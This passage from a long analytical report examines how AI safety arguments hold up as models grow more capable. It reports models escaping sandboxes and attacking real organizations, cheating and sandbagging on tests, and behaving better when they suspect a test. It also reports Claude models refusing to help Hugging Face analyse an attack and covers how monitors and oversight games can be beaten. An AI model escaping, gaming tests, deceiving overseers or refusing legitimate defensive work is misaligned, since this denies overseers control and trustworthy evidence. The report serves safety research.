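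Developers can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on the test tasks. Clymer and colleagues called fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best method then available, since a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. But there may be too few demonstrations, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that people didn't demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart add that people can't demonstrate skills no human has, such as finding a type of security flaw that nobody has thought of. A model might also fail on purpose, particularly if it recognizes the test.

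How much of the gap matters depends on who might cause the harm. To guard against misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but they lose most of these if someone steals the model or the company publishes it for download. If the concern is a model acting by itself, testers have to find whatever the model could find, which is much harder.

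Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. This is strictly true, but some failed tests are stronger evidence of inability than others. No one seriously expects better scaffolding to let GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing was often incoherent, plan a cyberattack. Clymer and colleagues recommend giving models easier versions of each dangerous task to see how close they are to being able to do it. A model that fails even the easy versions is probably safe in that respect, whereas one that narrowly fails the real task might pass with tools released soon after the test.

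### How long the argument lasts

Suppose general capability were all that mattered. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and in September it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Imagine that a developer has somehow established that models become dangerous at 190 (an invented number) and allows 5 points for later gains from better tools and prompting. With T for the threshold, C for the current score, m for the margin and g for yearly growth, the time left is

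$$t = \frac{T - C - m}{g} = \frac{190 - 174 - 5}{14} \approx 0.79 \text{ years}$$

or a little over nine months. Fairly small changes to the assumptions reduce this a lot.

| Assumptions | Time left |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.4 months |
| Later gains are worth 10 points, not 5 | 5.1 months |
| The true threshold is 185 | 5.1 months |
| Growth doubles to 28 points a year | 4.7 months |
| All three changes together | About two weeks |

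The nine-month limit applies to the tested model's successors, which makes it a question of carryover. The tested model itself stays at 174, so it remains below the threshold indefinitely as long as better tools add less than 16 points.

Progress also comes in jumps. The previous record on the index was 169, so Fable 5.2 added 5 points in one release. Three more releases like it would use up the margin, however many months they took. It is therefore safer to tie the expiry condition to a measured gain in capability as well as a date. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does roughly this by requiring a new assessment when a later version of a model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting its risks. For the most serious dangers, it also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn if a model might reach the real threshold before the next assessment.

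A general index can't replace tests of the particular ability, because abilities improve at different rates. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, while scores on hiding from oversight stayed about the same or fell. Barnett and Thiergart point out that early warnings work only if some easier ability reliably appears well before the dangerous one, and that a single improvement in training could produce both at once.

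### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

The best-known inability argument concerns scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm inside the company. The first is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own circumstances and use them. The second is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight of employees has generally stopped less skilled people from sabotaging a company.

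If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, showing that a model lacks either one is enough. DeepMind tested for both. In one stealth test, the model worked as a customer support agent and could resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system made occasional checks, so the model had to work out when it could break them without being caught. In one awareness test, the model had to notice that its settings prevented it from writing long answers, then change them. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed enough of these tests for DeepMind to conclude that it was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

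DeepMind reused the argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when the model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That judgment is reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but this reason for accepting the risk would not apply to a successor with the same tendency and better stealth.

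### The external review

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a detailed critique of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They spent about four person-months on the review and used Assurance 2.0, a method from other safety-critical industries. They listed "defeaters" (reasons why a step might fail), looked for real events that contradicted the premises, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion. To correct for the developer's bias toward its own case, they set out to show that the model wasn't safe to deploy.

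Their counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth are two software failures. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made one bad change without hiding it, and the normal checks missed it.

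Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is still a good counter-example, because a misaligned model with the same access could make a similar change on purpose and would only have to make it look like an ordinary mistake. People might well catch the model afterwards, but the computers would already have crashed.

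The review also questioned whether a model needs to have the two abilities itself to cause harm. A company's prompts, stored notes and internal documents may give an agent a great deal of information about its situation. An agent may also cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, without being especially good at hiding. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, though even this would not cover accidents in which an employee gives an agent far too much access.

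The reviewers found the tests narrower than they first appear. Nine of the 11 awareness tests can be solved in the same basic way, by noticing an obstacle and editing a settings file, so failing all nine is much less informative than failing nine different tests. Two of the stealth tests, on covering tracks and on evading an automated monitor, were good evidence of inability. A third was mild evidence of ability, since models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Overall, the reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

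The case depends on human oversight as well as on the model's weakness, so in Clymer and colleagues' terms it is partly a control argument. This makes it more fragile than a pure inability argument, because a model that is not stealthy enough to get past a careful reviewer may still get past one who has 500 AI-written changes to approve that day.

The review's most important objection for carryover is that the case has no proper period of validity. DeepMind expected the case to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but didn't connect this to any measurable condition. It gave a value for t in the formula above without giving the threshold, margin or growth rate behind it.

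DeepMind was also working to add the abilities that the case required the model to lack. An agent is more useful when it understands its circumstances, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which are also useful. Deception requires a sense of what people know and believe, which also improves a chatbot. This objection would hold even if every test were perfect. It applies less to weapons, since no AI company wants its model to be good at making them, although companies do want models that are good at biology.

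DeepMind took only a small part in the review. It explained beforehand what it meant by its main claim, and the reviewers offered it a draft to comment on. DeepMind had already acknowledged some of the objections in its paper: models can act faster than people, companies may supervise them less closely than employees, and the tests may be too specific. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that it had neither estimated these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they admitted they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. It is clearly valuable as research, and such detailed criticism was possible only because DeepMind published the case.

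In a follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the case to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They dropped DeepMind's assumption about oversight and treated capability growth during the period the claim covers as a separate challenge.

### How the argument has fared

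In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that companies would soon be unable to argue that their models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR said companies were implicitly relying on low test scores to justify their releases, and the scores were no longer low. For example, by September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released that July. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted models, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

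For weapons that already exist, the argument began to fail within months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making such weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic didn't say that Opus 4 could give such help. An inability argument fails as soon as the developer can't show inability, which normally happens some time before anyone shows that the model is dangerous.

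In 2025, Google DeepMind initially couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. DeepMind later revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm. Under the new version, the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had originally reached. The revision may be an improvement, since more knowledge of biology doesn't necessarily enable an attack. But changing the threshold between models makes it hard to infer a trend from their results.

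The cybersecurity tests also changed. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges, and DeepMind then turned to a new set of 13 that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none of them, so DeepMind concluded that it was still below the real threshold. Replacing a test that models have nearly mastered is sensible, and a complete attack is closer to the danger than one isolated step. But a company could keep finding harder tests for its models to fail and never conclude that they are dangerous.

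By late 2026 the scheming argument was weakening too. Google DeepMind had defined a formal level of stealth and situational awareness above which it can't rule out that a model without extra safeguards would significantly undermine human control. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this definition vague and said it was unclear which tests would decide whether a model had reached the level. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google introduced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, 2026, and at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners. In its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching this level. The same was true of its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

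That was less than 17 months after the original case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model reaches the stealth and awareness level, the framework requires DeepMind to show either that safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The first is a control argument and the second is a trustworthiness argument, so the company is moving through Clymer and colleagues' list of arguments much as they predicted.

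Anthropic now relies on inability at the higher of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with this judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

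Shlegeris was therefore right about the direction and roughly right about the timing for known weapons, but his prediction was too early for scheming at Google and for novel weapons. As the argument has failed at each threshold, companies have continued to use it at the next. A mistake about novel weapons would be more serious, because defenders have vaccines, treatments and detectors for some known weapons and would probably have none for a new one.

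### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) provides the best evidence that concerns about weapons are premature. In this randomized laboratory trial, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. One group had help from AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, which was not a significant difference.

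This suggests that written tests overstate the danger. By 2024, models were already close to experts at correcting laboratory instructions, but a beginner also needs steady hands, practice and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro similarly found that it might save time for people with technical training but was of little use to people with less, and sometimes made things worse for them.

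The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped, though, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%). A combined estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is probably the best guess, but no benefit is also quite possible.

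The result is also becoming outdated, because the trial ran in the summer of 2025 and companies had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published it. Trials like this are much better evidence than quizzes, but they are slow, so their results usually apply to models that people no longer use. Google DeepMind had the same problem when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro using early results from a laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

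### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can try to ensure that a model lacks a dangerous ability by removing the relevant material before training, instead of checking whether the model happens to lack it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

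Filtering training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning may bring it out. Filtering is particularly useful for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor them or take them back.

But the guarantee covers only what the model has learned. In the same study, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, where a search engine could also put it. A more capable model would presumably make better use of the same information. For an agent with internet access, filtering therefore protects mainly against misuse of knowledge that is hard to find online.

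A stronger model might also infer the filtered-out knowledge from the data that remains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a harmless version of this by fine-tuning a model on the distances between known cities and one labeled only with a number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, and more so in smaller models, so filtering may well become less effective as models improve.

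Identifying Paris from a list of distances is far easier than reconstructing advanced virology. How much a model can reconstruct probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A good chemist can often work out a route to a compound from general principles, so a model that knows enough ordinary chemistry might do the same. Nobody can reliably deduce which change to a virus would make it spread more easily, because that has to be found by experiment. Filtering should therefore stay effective longest for experimental results and practical laboratory knowledge, at least until models can run the experiments themselves.

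## Containment, supervision and tests against a stronger model

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it needs another way to prevent harm. It can run the model on a restricted computer, have people or another AI supervise the model's work, or test the model's behavior before release. How well each of these works depends partly on the capability gap between the model and whatever guards, supervises or tests it, which is what Garrabrant meant by relative scale.

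### How the gap sets the odds

Chess players describe gaps in skill with Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the same formula to guards and AI systems. If G is the guard's rating and M is the rating of the model trying to get past it, the guard succeeds with probability

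$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(M-G)/400}}$$

| Model's lead over the guard | Guard's chance of success |
|---|---|
| −200 points (the guard leads) | 76% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

The guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the model's. Suppose the two start with equal ratings. If both gain 300 points, the guard still wins half the time. If the model gains 300 and the guard gains 100, the guard's chance falls to 24%. If the gains are reversed, it rises to 76%. A property of this kind therefore weakens as models become more capable only if the guard improves more slowly than the models.

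Whether a safeguard keeps up with a stronger model depends on the kind of safeguard. A human reviewer's ability changes little from year to year, and security software stays the same until someone rewrites it. An AI monitor can improve as fast as the models it watches, as long as its owner keeps upgrading it.

The same model can also help both attackers and defenders. Mozilla has used a series of Claude models to find and fix security flaws in its Firefox browser, and a Mozilla engineer said that the remaining flaws became fewer and subtler with each round. But Claude Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This made Firefox more secure only because Mozilla had the new model before an attacker did.

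The formula can mislead if people extend it too far, because in some contests extra skill eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues allow for this by treating skill at a particular game, s, as a function of general capability, g, with a flat stretch at each end:

$$s(g) = \begin{cases} s_1 & g \le g_1 \\ s_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ s_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below g₁ the player is too weak to play, as a toddler is at chess. Between g₁ and g₂ performance rises with capability at the rate α. Above g₂ performance stops improving, so two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe would always draw. If a contest levels off while the guard is winning, the protection becomes neutral. The design checker that read the masses of two stars from the goal was probably an example, since the model had no move that could change the calculation. Most real computer systems are far more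 complicated, and nobody knows whether or where skill at breaking into them levels off.

### Containment in theory

Researchers worried about containment long before any AI could test it. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a very strict form, the "oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions. They examined ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

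An oracle is useful only if somebody reads its answers and acts on them. Even without a network connection, it could therefore affect the world by persuading its reader or by proposing a plan whose flaw the reader can't see. Removing the network connection closes that channel completely, but the protection on the remaining channel is the reader's judgment, which doesn't improve as the oracle becomes more capable.

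Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, went further and argued that strict containment is impossible. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

No program can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would hurt people. If such a checker existed, one could take any harmless program T and write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T stops, so the checker's result would reveal whether T stops, which Turing showed no program can determine in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world, so a checker would have to handle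 all such programs.

The logic is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about a particular program. People have proved important properties of real software, including the seL4 operating system kernel, despite Turing's theorem. A checker can also refuse to run anything it can't verify, though it will then refuse some harmless programs.

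Containment can also work without predicting what a program will do. A computer without a network connection can't send an email, no matter what program it runs.

The theorem's most important limit for this report is that it doesn't depend on a program's intelligence. A perfect harm checker is just as impossible for the programs on an ordinary laptop, so if undecidability made containment hopeless, containing those programs would be hopeless too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect containment to weaken as models improve. That expectation rests instead on the flaws in real barriers, which more capable models are better at finding.

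### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, during a cybersecurity test. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on the test. They got out through a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about, correctly inferred that the answers were at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and broke into its systems.

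Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents, spanning a handful of runs, in which an error had given the model internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and the model attacked real organizations, mistakenly believing they were part of the test. The earliest incident dated from April, and Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that nobody had noticed until the July audit. A fourth incident, from January, came to light later. Anthropic had used an AI agent for its first search, and the agent missed a whole set of transcripts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

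In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported a July incident in its own testing. It had deliberately switched on internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

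Only OpenAI's case clearly involved a model getting through a barrier meant to contain it. In Anthropic's cases the barrier was missing by mistake, and at AISI the testers had left it open on purpose. So not all of these incidents are evidence that models can now break out of their sandboxes.

The human errors are still relevant to carryover, because the same rate of mistakes does more damage when models are more capable. People have probably always misconfigured test environments, but it hardly mattered when models were too weak to do much with accidental internet access. That weakness made the setups look safer than they were.

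The guards have improved too, though not evenly, and their strength depends on which models they can use as well as which models exist. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. But when it asked leading Claude models to help with its defense, they refused because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face had to use a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead.

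AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes it had made by October 1. AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of tests and reconsidered how it designs them, and it was able to resume most of its work. Mistakes like these are quite fixable once people know about them, but unknown flaws are harder to plan for.

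### Being able to leave and trying to leave

Anthropic's division of risk into attempt and success applies to leaving a sandbox as well:

$$P(\text{leaves}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

The chance that an escape attempt succeeds depends on the model's ability, which is rising steeply. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and the result doesn't show that a model could evade a good security team. But a sandbox is also a computer system with defenses, so models that have become this much better at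 breaking into networks have probably also become better at breaking out of sandboxes. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity.

A model's propensity to try to escape can move in the opposite direction. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible to solve without getting out. Getting out was easy, so the results mostly reflect whether a model tried to. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

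| Model | Used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but left the sandbox less than a tenth as often, which is strong evidence against the idea that more capable models must be more inclined to escape. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Anthropic places Mythos 5.2 above its previous capability frontier, and METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

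Mythos 5.2 may be no easier to contain than Mythos 5, even though it tries to leave its sandbox in 3.1% of tasks rather than 39%. Suppose Mythos 5 would get out of a well-built sandbox in 1% of its attempts and Mythos 5.2 in 20% (both numbers are invented). The overall chance of escape per task would then rise from 0.39% to 0.62%. The success rate has to grow about thirteenfold to cancel out the drop in attempts, and nobody has published the numbers needed to tell whether it has.

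OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, did worse in a different test. AISI gave them entirely simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack third parties outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. These figures reflect ability as well as propensity, since a weaker model might start an attack and fail to finish it. But Astra often recognized the task's limits in its reasoning and went past them anyway. The behavior fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not on the list was out of scope, so some of it came from loosely worded rules.

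AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* compared models more broadly and found that the rate of cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. An AI monitor read the records of cybersecurity tests and flagged any attempt to break the rules or leave the task's scope. Every model made such attempts some of the time. AISI concluded that training methods strongly influence the behavior, as one would expect of a neutral property. In one case, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's own test infrastructure from outside. The attempt failed because the infrastructure was secure.

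Containment therefore depends on how often the model tries to leave, which is a neutral property, and how often it succeeds, which is a relative one. A developer can work on either, but good results on one are not evidence about the other.

### Supervising a stronger model

Unlike containment, supervision requires the supervisor to judge what the model is doing, often without being able to do the same work. To study how supervision changes with capability, Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games in which an opponent tries to defeat a guard.

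In Mafia, five villagers discuss which of them might be a secret killer, then vote. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source material picks one. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a working program, and the guard must say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, a fictional AI company's model tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

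The researchers had each model play both guard and opponent against the others, and calculated its Elo rating in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general capability, approximated by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better.

| Game | More capable opponents | More capable guards | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points ahead |
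|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Do better | Improve faster than opponents | 13.5% |
| Debate | About the same | Do better | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Do much better | Improve more slowly than opponents | 10.0% |
| Wargames | About the same | Do better | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, capability helped the guard more than the opponent. If both sides improved equally, supervision in those games would get stronger over time. The low percentages in the last column instead measure how a guard does when it starts far behind.

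Debate's 51.7% is the highest of these percentages, but a judge flipping a coin would get 50%. The models in the study had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed data. This assumes that skill does not level off.

That assumption is particularly doubtful for Backdoor Code. Weak models often failed to produce a hidden flaw that worked, and stronger ones failed less often. But the guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it. So far, stronger opponents have done better only because more of their flaws work. Their advantage should stop growing once nearly every attempt works, unless they also learn to hide flaws better. The 10% estimate may therefore be too pessimistic, although it would be rash to assume that models will never learn to do this.

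#### A chain of supervisors

A natural response to a large gap is to cross it in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. The percentages above already reflect the best number of steps for each game.

Let D be the total gap in capability and A the guard's advantage when the two sides are equally capable. If a point of general capability is worth one point in the game for both sides, the opponent's lead at each of n steps is D/n − A. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain does is

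$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}}\right)^n$$

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Steps | No advantage for the guard | 600-point advantage for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 65% |

Adding steps helps a lot, up to a point, when the game favors the guard, and only makes things worse when it doesn't. So supervising in stages depends heavily on finding tasks where checking is much easier than cheating. The formula also treats the steps as independent. If a model passed one step with a hidden flaw, it might be lenient toward the same flaw in its successor, and the real odds would be worse than the calculated ones.

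Even a high success rate may not be enough if people need to repeat the process. If each round fails with probability p and rounds come at intervals of τ, the chance of having had no failure by time t is

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

If each round has a 5% chance of failure and a new round comes every two months, the chance of having avoided failure falls to one half after about 27 months, even though the failure rate per round stays the same. A supervisor that only keeps pace with the models would hold the property steady and still fail eventually.

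The games are much simpler than real supervision. The researchers also prompted the opponents to be deceptive, so the results don't show how often a model would deceive without being asked. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked, across AISI's tests of new models, the properties that let a supervisor catch a misbehaving agent. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

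### Recognizing a test

A behavioral test is also loosely a contest, because the tester wants the situation to seem real and a capable model may notice that it isn't.

Researchers disagree about how models' ability to recognize tests changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that internal signs of test recognition grew as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, which would allow predictions about larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) checked this with 11 models in three families and found no such law. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal went up and down with size or was weaker in larger models.

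Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. The earlier study left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, possibly because the models had seen the test questions in training. The later study looked for signs of memorized questions and found none that explained its results. Both studies measure whether a researcher can detect from a model's internal activity that the model registers a test. The later study found that this does not always match the model's behavior, so a model may register something test-like without using that information.

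The trend is clearer among the leading models. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic has used a different measure for newer models, in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity and a judge scores how much awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

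*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't conflict with the 43%, because the tests were different and a model can consider that possibility without acting on it.

#### What suspicion could do to a score

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, the test will show misbehavior in

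$$0.96 \times 0\% + 0.04 \times 5\% = 0.2\%$$

of cases. In real use, where it suspects a test far less often, the rate could be close to 5%, or about 25 times what the test showed.

A tester would also need many more attempts to see the problem. At a rate of 5%, 59 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one bad case, while at 0.2% the same chance requires about 1,500.

The effect on comparisons between models may be worse. An older model with the same tendencies that suspects only 30% of tests would misbehave 3.5% of the time when tested, so the newer model would seem to have improved more than seventeenfold even though its tendencies were unchanged. This is one reason to be careful with alignment scores that rise from one release to the next.

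All of this assumes that suspicion changes behavior. If it doesn't, the test shows 5% and is exactly right, even at 96% suspicion. If suspicion only cuts misbehavior from 5% to 4%, the test shows 4.04%. The 96% figure alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

#### Experiments on whether behavior changes

Researchers can test whether suspicion of being tested improves a model's behavior by reducing that suspicion. When Anthropic weakened the internal activity that represents "this is a test" in Mythos Preview while it was working, the model's behavior got slightly worse. When the company did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models. So suspicion seems to improve behavior in tests, by an amount that varies between models. These experiments are the most direct evidence available, but interfering with a model's internal activity can disturb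 other things too, so the change in behavior may not come entirely from reduced suspicion.

For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic has reported how often the model suspects a test but very little about how much, or in which direction, this changes its behavior. The criticism is fair, because the size of the effect matters more to a reader than the frequency of suspicion. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox results could be due to the model behaving better because it thought it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether a similar improvement in newer models came from better training or from recognizing the evaluation. Both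 probably contributed. If suspicion alone explained the twelvefold fall, its effect would have to be very large. The experiment on Mythos Preview found only a small effect, but that was a different model.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and went ahead. If a model sincerely believed this, it would misbehave more in tests than in real life.

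However, the model's justifications were often invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So the belief that nobody was real doesn't explain all of its behavior, and sometimes looks more like an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the model also attacked without that belief.

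A model may also fail tests of ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* lists some possible motives from Anthropic's 2026 risk report, such as improving the model's chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces. Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more able than it is. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand to catch cheating, but warns that this slows testing. It also warns that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either, because models in AISI's experiments described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time.

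#### Whether testers can keep up

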